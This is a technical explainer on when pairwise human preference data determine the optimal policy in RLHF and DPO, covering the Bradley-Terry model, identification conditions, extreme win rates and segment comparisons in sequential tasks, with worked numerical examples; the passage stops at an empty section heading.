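# When pairwise preference data determine the optimal aligned policy

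## Comparisons, rewards and the policy to be recovered

Preference-based alignment methods train a language model on human judgements of its outputs. An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one. Training on many such choices makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response that people favoured. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model first learns from the choices to score responses, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score highly. Other methods train the language model directly on the choices. Developers rely on comparisons because, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, people are far better at recognising an acceptable answer than at spelling out what makes it acceptable.

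A comparison records which option won but not how much better it was, and the training objective needs those amounts. Whether unlimited comparisons would determine a unique best new model, or would fit several quite different models equally well, depends on what one assumes about how people choose.

### Collecting the comparisons

Here a language model is a policy, a rule π(y|x) that gives the probability of each response y to a prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference training. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, describe the usual routine for collecting preference data. The developer samples a small number of responses to each prompt from π_ref, and annotators label either one pair or every pair among them (six pairs for four responses). Because labels cost far more than responses, Han and colleagues study generating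 many responses and sending only the most informative pairs to annotators.

The win rate for a pair of responses is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to y' for the given prompt. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, define it as an average over people, so the randomness comes from which annotator is asked. As Halpern and colleagues observe, the standard pipeline instead treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared judgement, although users do differ in what they want. Under either interpretation, unlimited independent labels on a pair determine its win rate exactly but give no other information about the pair.

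### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from win rates to a policy one needs a quantity worth maximising and a rule that connects it to choices. The quantity is a reward r(x,y), a number for how good response y is as an answer to prompt x. The rule is nearly always the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

P(y beats y' | x) = σ( (r(x,y) − r(x,y')) / τ ), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

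The logistic function σ equals one half when the two rewards are equal and rises towards 1 as the gap grows. The choice temperature τ sets how noisy choices are for a given gap. A response whose reward is one unit higher than the other's wins 73 percent of the time at τ = 1 and 62 percent at τ = 2, and its win rate approaches 100 percent as τ shrinks to zero. Only the gap divided by τ enters the formula, so temperature and the scale of the reward are confounded. Most papers leave τ out, which amounts to setting it to 1. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) is among the few that write out a version with another value.

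The mechanism can be pictured as an annotator who perceives each reward with an independent random error and picks the response with the higher perceived reward. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the result is exactly the logistic function, as Halpern and colleagues note. Other error distributions produce other curves. The increasing curve that turns a reward gap into a win rate is called the link function.

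Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 1 and 0, and τ = 1. A's reward is one unit higher than B's, so A beats B with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. B beats C with the same probability, and A beats C with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88.

A developer sees the labels and has to infer the rewards from them. In RLHF, a reward model, usually a neural network, gives each response a score, and training adjusts the scores to maximise the probability of the observed labels under the formula. It does this by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)) over the labelled pairs, where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one.

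### The objective and its solution

Given a reward, the simplest policy would always return the top-scoring response. Developers don't want that, because a model that chases the score can drift a long way from the one they started with. They put a price on the drift:

J(π) = E_x [ E_{y∼π} r(x,y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ].

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The KL coefficient β is the price, in units of reward, of one unit of divergence. (The letters vary between papers: Azar and colleagues write τ for this price, Halpern and colleagues use β for its inverse, and Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, writes the price as 1/η.)

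The best policy has a closed form, and the derivation is short. Fix a prompt and drop x from the notation. Since r(y) = β log e^(r(y)/β), the objective for that prompt is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [ r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ] = β Σ_y π(y) log( π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / π(y) ).

The terms π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) don't sum to one over the responses. Call their sum Z, divide by it, and the result is a proper policy:

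π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Putting this back into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy. Azar and colleagues prove this in an appendix for any finite set of responses and any β above zero. The last line also shows that a policy π falls short of the optimum by exactly β KL(π ‖ π*).

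In the example, with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the three weights are in the proportion e² : e : 1, or 7.39 : 2.72 : 1. The optimal policy therefore gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and its objective is 1.31. The reference policy has no divergence penalty, so its objective is its average reward, 1.00. A policy that always answers A has a reward of 2 but a penalty of log 3 ≈ 1.10, which leaves an objective of 0.90, lower than the reference policy's. Halving β to 0.5 changes the optimal probabilities to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

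If one response has one more unit of reward than another, its ratio of optimal to reference probability is e^(1/β) times as large. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy, because the constant cancels against Z. The optimal policy also depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy were (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) instead of uniform, the optimal policy would be about (0.41, 0.15, 0.44), and C, the worst response, would still be the most common. A response with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under the optimal policy, whatever its reward.

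### Direct preference optimisation

Classical RLHF looks for π* by reinforcement learning, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them with the reward model and shifts the policy towards the ones that score well. Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, known as DPO, begins by solving the closed form for the reward:

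r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same number for both responses in a comparison, so it drops out of the difference. Substituting into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves

P(y beats y' | x) = σ( (β/τ) [ log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − log(π*(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x)) ] ).

The right-hand side no longer contains the reward, so for a given β and τ its only unknown is the policy. DPO sets τ to 1, replaces π* with a trainable policy, and fits that policy to the observed labels by maximum likelihood. In the example, the uniform reference policy cancels and log(0.67/0.24) is about 1, so the formula recovers the win rate of A over B, σ(1) ≈ 0.73.

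Azar and colleagues note that the DPO objective and the two-stage pipeline have the same optimum if the Bradley-Terry model fits the win rates perfectly. DPO removes a stage of training but extracts no extra information from the labels. A developer who uses DPO therefore faces the same ambiguities as one who fits a reward model, even with unlimited comparisons.

### When data identify a policy

Economists worked out the vocabulary for this kind of problem in the 1940s. In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, Koopmans (1949) split inference into two steps, first from the observations to the probability distribution behind them, and then from that distribution to the quantities in the theory. Identification concerns only the second step. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) asks whether we would know the quantity we care about if we knew the whole population from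 which the data come. This question logically comes before any question about estimation.

Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent if they give the data the same probability distribution. A quantity is identified if it takes the same value under all observationally equivalent hypotheses. Dufour and Hsiao (2008) illustrate this in their economics dictionary entry, *identification*, with a normally distributed variable whose mean is μ₁ − μ₂. Observations determine the difference, but the pairs (5, 3) and (12, 10) give the data the same distribution, so even a larger sample cannot distinguish them. Adding an assumption, such as μ₂ = 3μ₁, identifies both μ₁ and μ₂.

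In alignment, a hypothesis fully specifies how the labels arise, including a reward for every response and anything else the choice model leaves open, such as the temperature. The distribution of the data depends on how often collection produces each pair and on each pair's win rate. The developer chooses, and so knows, π_ref and β. The data therefore identify the optimal policy π* if all hypotheses that imply the same win rates on those pairs also imply the same π*. The data need not identify the reward itself. Knox and colleagues set a similar standard in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), where a preference model counts as identifiable if infinite, exhaustive preferences suffice to infer a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. They treat identifiability as a property of the model that generates the preferences, regardless of which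 algorithm later learns from them.

Preference data can fail to determine the optimal policy when annotators only ever compare A with B. Suppose one hypothesis gives C a reward of 0 and another gives it 5, and both imply a win rate of 0.73 for A over B. The data cannot distinguish these hypotheses, but the optimal policy puts 9 percent of its probability on C under the first and 94 percent under the second. Azar and colleagues construct a case of the same type, in which their training loss has infinitely many minimisers. A training run would still return a single policy without any warning, and which one would depend on things like the starting point and the optimiser.

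A trained model can also miss π* because of estimation error, which comes from having too few labels and is unrelated to identification. Azar and colleagues imagine a pair whose true win rate is 0.8 and a handful of labels that all favour the same response, which happens about a third of the time with five labels. The estimated win rate is then 1, which no finite reward gap can produce, and the fitted policy gives the losing response a probability of zero however high the developer sets β. More labels reduce this error. For DPO, Han and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the remaining loss, and both depend on which pairs the annotators labelled.

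Optimisation failure is a fault in the search. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to write film reviews with positive sentiment, with a classifier supplying the true reward. PPO had access to that reward but still achieved a worse trade-off between reward and divergence than DPO, which was trained only on comparisons. This suggests that PPO's search fell short. A better optimiser might fix that, but it would not help the developer whose annotators never saw C.

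### Reward, policy, ranking and best response

How much the data must determine depends on what they are used for. The table compares the running example with three other sets of rewards, all with τ = 1, β = 1 and a uniform reference policy.

| Rewards of A, B, C | Optimal policy | Ranking | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | A, B, C | A |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | A, B, C | A |
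| 2, 1.5, 0 | 0.57, 0.35, 0.08 | A, B, C | A |
| 2, 0, 1 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | A, C, B | A |

The reward is the most demanding target. It matters to anyone who wants to read the scores as a measure of how well off people are, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) advises caution there because comparisons give only reward differences, and only for the pairs that the data cover. For alignment, the reward is usually a means. Halpern and colleagues point out that a learned reward matters only insofar as optimising it produces a policy that people would endorse.

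Recovering the whole policy requires slightly less information than recovering the reward. Given π_ref and β, the policy determines all the reward gaps between responses to the same prompt but nothing else about the reward, so the first two rows have the same policy. The policy depends on the sizes of these gaps as well as the order of the responses. Raising B's reward from 1 to 1.5 doesn't change the order, but it moves a tenth of the probability to B.

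The direction of each reward gap is enough to rank the responses. Under a shared reward and any link function that treats the two responses symmetrically, the better response wins more than half the time, so a developer can rank responses by their win rates without knowing the link function. *Sign-SZPO* (2025), a proposed method for training when the link function is unknown, relies on this by estimating only the sign of each reward difference, which is much easier to recover from preferences than its size.

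Identifying the best response is the weakest goal, and sometimes it is all that is needed, for instance when a developer samples several answers and uses the reward model to choose one. Kang shows that with n comparisons drawn from the reference policy, the expected loss from choosing the response with the highest fitted reward shrinks exponentially in n, while the existing guarantee for the full policy shrinks only as 1/n. The result assumes that the learner has the right family of reward functions and that, under every function in it, the best response leads all others by some fixed margin. The margin is a strong assumption for open-ended text, where a good answer often has a near-duplicate with slightly different wording, though confusing the two loses little reward.

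These results concern speed in a setting where enough data would eventually reveal the policy as well. The same difference in difficulty remains with unlimited data. A beats B 73 percent of the time in the first row of the table and 62 percent in the third. Either figure is enough to rank A above B, but finding the right probability for B also requires knowing how a reward gap translates into a win rate.

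## One shared reward and a known choice model

Suppose that all users share one reward, that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the developer knows the temperature τ. Unlimited comparisons then determine the optimal policy, provided that a chain of comparisons links all the responses to each prompt, every win rate lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the family of policies searched during training contains the optimal one.

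### From win rates to the policy

Fix a prompt and let p be the win rate of y over y'. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the reward gap gives

r(y) − r(y') = τ log( p / (1 − p) ).

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of a win. In the running example with τ = 1, A beats B 73 percent of the time, so the odds are e ≈ 2.72 and the reward gap is log e = 1.

Gaps add up along a chain. If annotators compare A with B and B with C, then

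r(A) − r(C) = [r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] = 1 + 1 = 2,

even if nobody ever saw A next to C. So if some chain of comparisons links every response to every other, the win rates fix all the reward gaps for that prompt. The only thing they leave open is a constant that raises or lowers all the rewards together. Since annotators compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt has its own constant, c(x).

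This constant has no effect on the optimal policy, because it multiplies both the numerator of the closed form and the sum Z by e^(c/β), which cancels. That completes the proof. One can also skip the reward and write the policy directly in terms of the win rate:

π*(y) / π*(y') = [ π_ref(y) / π_ref(y') ] × ( p / (1 − p) )^(τ/β).

With τ = β and a uniform reference policy, the odds of the model producing y rather than y' equal the odds of y being preferred to y'. The developer needs to know τ because it appears in the exponent.

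A developer who wants a unique reward can fix the constant by convention. Han and colleagues require the rewards for each prompt to sum to zero, which turns 2, 1, 0 into 1, 0, −1. The convention is harmless, but it does mean that scores for different prompts aren't comparable. A response that scores 3 on one prompt need not be better than a response that scores 1 on another. For the KL-regularised objective this doesn't matter, because a shift c(x) adds the same amount, the average of c(x) over prompts, to the objective of every policy. (Shifts can matter when a reward accrues at every step and episodes vary in length.)

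With four responses to a prompt, three well-chosen pairs out of the six are enough. The other three can then be used to test the model. If A beats B and B beats C, each with odds of e, then A must beat C with odds of e², a win rate of 0.88. An observed rate of 0.80 would mean no reward fits all three pairs under this link function.

### Responses that no chain reaches

Now remove every comparison that involves C. The A–B win rate still fixes π(A)/π(B) at e, for β = 1 and a uniform reference policy. But the reward of C can be any number, and each number gives a different optimal policy:

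| Reward of C (A = 2, B = 1) | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.28 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2.31 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 6.91 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

In general, π(C) = e^c / (e² + e + e^c), where c is the reward of C, so π(C) can take any value between 0 and 1. If C's true reward is 0 but training returns the policy in the third row, the objective is 0.75, which is lower than the 1.00 that the reference policy achieves without training.

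The comparisons must connect all the responses, directly or through a chain, even if every response already appears in the data. Suppose annotators compare A with B and C with D, but make no comparisons across the two pairs. All four responses have known win rates, but the total probability that the optimal policy assigns to A and B could be any value between 0 and 1. One more comparison, such as B with C, would determine it. If the comparisons split the responses into k unconnected groups, k − 1 numbers per prompt remain undetermined.

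Developers rarely check for chains of comparisons, because the usual way of sampling produces them. If the two responses in each pair come independently from a distribution μ, any two responses in the support of μ (those with positive probability) have a positive chance of being compared, so the comparisons link the whole support. The optimal policy π* gives zero probability to responses outside the support of π_ref, so those need not be compared. The data therefore determine π* if the support of μ includes the support of π_ref.

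Azar and colleagues prove a version of this for their own training loss, identity preference optimisation, which has a different target from RLHF. They write the loss as a function of the policy's logits, the scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. This function is a bowl-shaped quadratic that is flat only in the direction that adds the same number to every logit, which doesn't change the policy. So exactly one policy minimises the loss, provided that μ and π_ref have the same support. The same reasoning covers DPO with unlimited data. For each pair, the expected loss has exactly one minimum, at the gap that reproduces the win rate, and the chain of compared pairs then determines the policy.

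Sampling pairs from the reference policy satisfies the condition in principle, because a language model gives every string of tokens positive probability unless the sampler excludes unlikely tokens. But any actual dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

### Several minimisers of the DPO loss

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, make this gap their main objection to DPO. A prompt has infinitely many possible responses, because a response can be a token sequence of any length. They prove that if even one response never appears in the data, the DPO loss has either no minimiser or more than one.

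The proof constructs a second minimiser from any policy π̂ that minimises the loss, using a response y° that never appears in the data. It multiplies the probability of every other response by the same factor, say one half, and gives the freed probability to y°. This keeps the ratios between the other responses the same, and the DPO loss depends only on those ratios, so the loss doesn't change. In the running example, with C as the missing response, (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) becomes (0.33, 0.12, 0.55). Any factor between 0 and 1 works, so there are infinitely many minimisers, only one of which is π*.

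The result is correct, but how much it matters depends on two things. The first is whether "never" refers to the sampling distribution or to the dataset. If pairs come from a reference policy with full support, every response has a nonzero probability of appearing, so the problem disappears with unlimited data but remains with any real dataset. The second is whether the model can change the probability of y° relative to all other responses without changing anything else, as the recipe does. A neural network can't easily do this because its parameters are shared, so training on some responses also changes the probabilities of others. Its architecture and starting point then determine which of the many minimisers it reaches, and nothing guarantees that this is π*.

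Hong and colleagues offer some evidence that the rewards implied by DPO are inaccurate for responses outside the comparison data. They took responses written for other prompts and measured the reward that a DPO-trained model implies for them, β log(π/π_ref). An answer to a different question is almost certainly worse than a rejected answer to the right one, so its implied reward should be far lower, but they found that it was not substantially lower. This would be expected if the comparisons don't constrain the rewards of such responses, although too little training could also explain it.

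### Modelling the overall favourite

Their remedy is to model a different kind of choice. Instead of the probability that y beats one other response, they consider the probability that people prefer y to every other response:

p(y) = e^(r(y)) / Σ_z e^(r(z)).

They call this the infinite preference model. It is an energy-based model, meaning that it assigns a score to each possible outcome and makes the outcome's probability proportional to the exponential of that score. Here the normalizing sum covers every response, so the distribution of favourites directly determines the difference in reward between any two responses through r(y) − r(y') = log(p(y)/p(y')). No response is left unconnected to the others, and the best-fitting policy is unique. To keep the sum finite, they assume that people could favour only a finite set of responses and that all others have a reward of minus infinity.

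The uniqueness result requires overall favourites, which pairwise data don't contain. The winner of a pair has beaten only one rival, but Hong and colleagues use it as a stand-in for a response that beats them all. Their training loss, called energy preference alignment (EPA), contrasts each winner with the response it beat and with a few responses taken from other prompts in the same batch. Without those borrowed responses, EPA is the same as DPO. The borrowed responses can be seen as adding free comparisons in which the developer, rather than an annotator, declares the loser. These comparisons connect some off-topic text to the chain, but they give no information about a fluent, relevant answer that nobody has sampled, which is the harder case for a developer.

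Hong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses labelled by GPT-4. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo judges a model's answers against its own, the length-adjusted win rate was 17.4 percent for DPO and 19.2 percent for EPA with two borrowed responses per winner. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, DPO scored 7.55 and EPA scored 7.71. When training could also use all four responses UltraFeedback has for each prompt, EPA's AlpacaEval win rate reached 22.0 percent, against 17.3 percent for the best alternative.

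The gains are real but provide little evidence about uniqueness. In theory, more borrowed responses should reduce the approximation error. But with ordinary pairs, the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 21.1 percent with one borrowed response to 16.6 percent with six, which is below DPO's. EPA also overfitted more slowly than DPO, so it may help mostly by keeping the model from drifting into nonsensical output. That would fit Hong and colleagues' finding that EPA beat DPO when the policy was far from the reference policy, while the two methods were indistinguishable when it was close. They call EPA's extra computation and memory a major handicap.

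### Win rates of zero and one

The second condition can easily fail, because some answers are so plainly wrong that nobody picks them. If y beats y' every time, the odds are infinite, and so is the reward gap. Azar and colleagues point out that the optimal policy then gives y' zero probability whatever the KL coefficient, and that the same happens when there are only a handful of labels and they all favor y.

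To see why a high price on divergence doesn't help, consider what the price would have to outweigh. A policy that always answers y has a divergence of log(1/π_ref(y)) from the reference policy. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and β = 10, the penalty is 10 × log 2 ≈ 6.9. That is a lot compared with a reward gap of 1, but it is finite, and an infinite gap outweighs it. The regularisation loses its grip gradually as win rates approach 1:

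| Win rate of y over y' | Reward gap (τ = 1) | π*(y) at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.61 |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 0.72 |
| 0.999999 | 13.8 | 0.80 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 |

The first three rows are hard to tell apart in practice, since a developer would need around a million labels to see one upset in the third. Yet their optimal policies differ noticeably. Azar and colleagues make a related criticism of the log-odds scale, on which a small improvement near certainty counts for as much as a large one near 50 percent. Raising the preference probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the reward gap, and so does raising it from 0.50 to 0.91.

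For a comparison to work as a link, each response must also win sometimes. Suppose A always beats C, B always beats C, and nobody compares A with B. Both reward gaps to C are infinite, so subtracting them doesn't give the gap between A and B. The optimal policy gives C zero probability, but it could split the probability between A and B in any way.

Finite datasets often contain observed win rates of 100%, even when the true win rates are moderate. Azar and colleagues simulated 1,000 responses that people like equally, with a uniform reference policy, so the optimal policy is also uniform. They drew 1,000 comparisons at random. Each response appears in about two comparisons on average, so many have only wins or only losses, and roughly one in seven doesn't appear at all. DPO pushed the probabilities of a few responses with only wins close to 1 and those of responses with only losses to numerical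 zero. Raising β hardly helped. In a smaller version with 100 responses, DPO approached the uniform policy as the number of comparisons grew, as expected if sampling error is the cause.

For a finite dataset, fitted rewards exist and are unique up to a constant shift only if, however the responses are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. If one group has won every comparison with the other, raising all of its rewards together always improves the fit, so no finite rewards fit best.

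In classical RLHF, developers usually regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. Azar and colleagues think this explains why RLHF is more robust here than DPO. Regularisation does stabilise training, but the size of the gap between scores then depends on the regulariser rather than on what people chose, so a different regulariser would give a different policy. Identity preference optimisation instead stays close to the reference policy by replacing the log-odds with the win rate, which is bounded, but this changes what the policy is supposed to maximise.

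If the true gap is large but finite, it is better to collect comparisons with responses of intermediate quality. For a gap of 10 with τ = 1, the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. Four intermediate responses, spaced two units apart, divide the gap into five steps with a win rate of 0.88 each, and a few hundred labels per step give a usable estimate. The method relies heavily on the logistic curve, because it uses moderate win rates to infer an extreme one that nobody has measured.

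### When the policy class leaves out the optimum

So far the policy could be any set of probabilities, but a real network can produce only some of them. The third condition, usually called realisability, is that π* is one of these.

Without it, the result of DPO depends on how often annotators see each pair, even with unlimited labels. Suppose the network always gives A and B the same probability. It then can't represent the optimal policy, (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). The best policy it can represent treats A and B as if each had their average reward of 1.5, which gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). If annotators label the pairs A–B and A–C, which form a chain, the A–B labels have no influence because the network's implied reward gap between A and B is always zero. DPO fits the A–C win rate exactly and returns (0.47, 0.47, 0.06). If they label A–B and B–C instead, DPO returns (0.42, 0.42, 0.16). Each result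 is the unique minimum of the DPO loss for its data, but neither is the best policy the network can represent.

In this example RLHF would do better than DPO. A reward model with a separate score for each response recovers 2, 1 and 0 from either set of pairs, and reinforcement learning can then find the best policy the network can produce. Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same optimum even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, as long as some finite reward minimises the loss. But their proof allows every possible policy, so the equivalence can fail when the network is restricted.

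### Many parameters, one policy

A policy can be unique even when its parameters are not. For example, logits of (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5) give the same probabilities. Swapping two hidden units in a neural network, along with their connections, also gives a different list of weights with exactly the same outputs. No amount of preference data can determine which list is right, but this doesn't matter because both give the same policy.

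Han and colleagues separate this harmless ambiguity from the harmful kind by examining how each possible comparison responds to a small change in the parameters θ. For a pair e, let u_θ(e) be the reward gap that the policy implies. Its gradient g(e; θ) shows how the gap changes with each parameter. If a direction in parameter space is at right angles to the gradients of all possible pairs, a small step in that direction changes no gap and therefore leaves the policy unchanged. The remaining directions make up the identifiable subspace H, the span of all the gradients at the optimum.

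With one logit per response and β = 1, the gradients for A–B, B–C and A–C are (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1) and (1, 0, −1). The last is the sum of the other two, so they span a plane, the set of vectors whose entries sum to zero. The direction orthogonal to this plane is (1, 1, 1), which shifts all logits equally. Without the comparisons with C, the labelled pairs span only the line through (1, −1, 0) and lose the direction (1, 1, −2). This loss matters because that direction lies inside H and moves probability between C and the other two responses. Han and colleagues therefore require the labelled pairs to span all of H. They show that, when each response has its own logit, this is equivalent to requiring a chain of comparisons that connects the responses to each prompt.

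In models with shared parameters, the requirement can be much weaker. Suppose that the reward is θ times the number of worked examples in a response, and that A has two, B has one and C has none. The A–B win rate gives θ = 1, which fixes the reward of C and therefore the whole policy, although nobody compared C with anything. This kind of generalisation makes preference training feasible for language models, but it assumes that the same reward formula holds for responses nobody compared. If people like C for its brevity, the fitted policy will give C a probability of 9 percent when the optimal policy would give it far more, even though the model fits the A–B labels perfectly.

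Han and colleagues note that, for neural networks, the DPO loss may have several global minimisers even with unlimited data, and that training may reach a different one depending on the starting point. They rule this out by assumption because their bounds measure the distance between the fitted and optimal parameters. The assumption is stronger than necessary for determining the policy alone. If the network can represent π*, every global minimiser reproduces all the win rates in the data. If the comparisons also link all the responses, every global minimiser gives the same policy, even if the parameters differ.

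### Choosing which pairs to label

Under these conditions, any set of pairs that spans H leads to the same policy in the end, but some sets get there with fewer labels. Han and colleagues show that the shortfall in the objective after n labels is proportional, up to constants, to

(1/n) × trace( I Σ⁻¹ ).

The matrix I measures how sensitive the policy is to each direction in parameter space, and Σ measures how much information the labelled pairs give about that direction (the inverse is taken within H). The trace is large when the labels give little information about directions the policy is sensitive to. In the running example, the trace is 0.61 if annotators split their labels between A–B and B–C, and 0.49 if they divide them equally among all three pairs. By this criterion, the first plan needs about a quarter more labels for the same result. The trace grows without limit as the share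 of labels that involve C shrinks to zero.

The best choice of pairs depends on the optimal policy, which the developer doesn't yet know. Han and colleagues use the reference policy instead and prove that this makes the design worse by at most a factor that depends on how far apart the two policies are. In simulations, this substitute performed almost as well as the ideal design. Choosing pairs uniformly was less efficient. Drawing pairs in proportion to their probability under the reference policy did poorly, and in one of the two simulations it hardly improved with more labels. Meeting the support condition may therefore not be enough in practice. The reference policy in these simulations could produce every response, but it concentrated on a few and so rarely generated the comparisons that mattered.

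Han and colleagues also tested the method on language models. With GPT-2-large and 175 labelled comparisons of film reviews, the selected pairs gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence than arbitrary ones. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 50 or 60 percent of the pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, selected by their method from about 160,000. GPT-4.1 preferred this model's answers more often than those of a model trained on an arbitrary subset of the same size. They caution that their assumptions, including realisability and coverage, may hold only approximately for large networks. Their method also chooses all the pairs before any labels arrive, so it can't request more comparisons of a response that the first labels show to be important.

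## Comparisons between sequences of actions

A robot or a game-playing program acts many times, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Annotators who judge such systems usually compare two short stretches of behaviour, called segments. To learn from their choices, a developer has to make an assumption about how they weigh what happens during a segment against the situation it leads to.

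The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward and moves to a new state, possibly at random. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less, by multiplying a reward t steps from now by γ^t. Most work on this case leaves out the KL penalty, so an optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward. If several policies tie, the data must determine the whole set of optimal policies.

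### Partial return and regret

The usual assumption is that people add up the rewards within each segment. If R₁ and R₂ are these sums, known as partial returns, then

P(segment 1 beats segment 2) = σ( (R₁ − R₂) / τ ).

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox and colleagues object that comparing segments by partial return ignores where they begin and end. They imagine one car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't yet hit, and another escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first segment has the higher partial return, because the scrape reduces the second's, but most people would prefer the second.

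Their alternative is regret. Let V*(s) be the highest expected total reward available from state s, and Q*(s,a) the highest available after taking action a there. The regret of the action is V*(s) − Q*(s,a), which is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. If D₁ and D₂ are the total regrets of the two segments, then

P(segment 1 beats segment 2) = σ( (D₂ − D₁) / τ ).

Suppose every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, so under the partial-return model each is preferred half the time. Under the regret model with τ = 1, the steps towards the goal are preferred 98 percent of the time. They have zero regret, while the steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent wastes two steps and needs two more to undo them.

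### Labels without noise

If annotators judge by partial return and never make mistakes, their labels give only the order of the partial returns. In one of Knox and colleagues' counterexamples, an agent can take a safe exit worth 0 or a gamble that wins w or loses 10 with equal probability. For any positive w, annotators prefer a win to the safe exit and the safe exit to a loss. But the gamble's expected return is (w − 10)/2, so the agent should gamble if w is 11 and take the safe exit if w is 9.

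The same thing can happen without randomness. Suppose the agent can leave a building directly, with a penalty of 10, or by a two-step detour, with a penalty of 4 per step. The detour is better, but the direct exit would be better if the penalty were 6 per detour step. Annotators who compare single steps give the same labels in both cases, because 4 and 6 are both less than 10.

Noise helps because the size of a reward gap can be inferred from the frequency of mistakes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that logistic comparisons are less ambiguous than noiseless ones for this reason, but they warn that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. Large gaps again require a huge number of labels to measure. With τ = 1, the safe exit beats a win about once in 60,000 comparisons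 if w is 11 and about once in 8,100 if w is 9.

Asking about the gamble itself is easier. An annotator's choice between the safe exit and an even chance of w or −10 shows whether w is above 10, even if the annotator never makes a mistake. Skalse and colleagues prove that a full set of choices between gambles determines the reward up to its scale and other changes that don't affect optimal behaviour.

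### Tasks that can end early

Another failure persists with noisy labels. Suppose an agent can continue at each step, for a reward of −1, or finish, for a reward of 1. The task ends when the agent finishes, or after the fifth step at the latest. Now add 2 to the reward of every step.

| | Original rewards | 2 added per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for continuing | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for finishing | 1 | 3 |
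| Win rate of finishing over continuing (τ = 1) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Total reward if the agent finishes at step 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total reward if the agent finishes at step 5 | −3 | 7 |

Adding 2 to the reward at every step raises the total reward of an n-step segment by 2n. This doesn't change the difference in total reward between two segments of the same length, so their win rates stay the same too. But an agent that finishes at step n earns 2 − n under the original rewards and 2 + n under the new ones, so the optimal policy changes from finishing as early as possible to finishing as late as possible. Adding a constant doesn't change the optimal policy when a model gives one response per prompt, but here the policy receives the constant at every step, so slower policies receive more.

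Comparing segments of different lengths solves the problem. Under the original rewards, finishing at once has a total of 1 and continuing before finishing has a total of 0, so finishing at once wins 73 percent of the time. Under the new rewards, the totals are 3 and 4, so finishing at once wins only 27 percent of the time.

Knox and colleagues add comparisons between segments of different lengths by padding the shorter segment with zero-reward steps. This assumes that annotators see no value in the time after a task ends. Knox and colleagues concede that this may be false, for instance if finishing frees the agent for other work. Other researchers normalise the rewards or force all episodes to have the same length. These choices also fix the constant, but the researchers usually give no reason for its value.

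### An unknown discount factor

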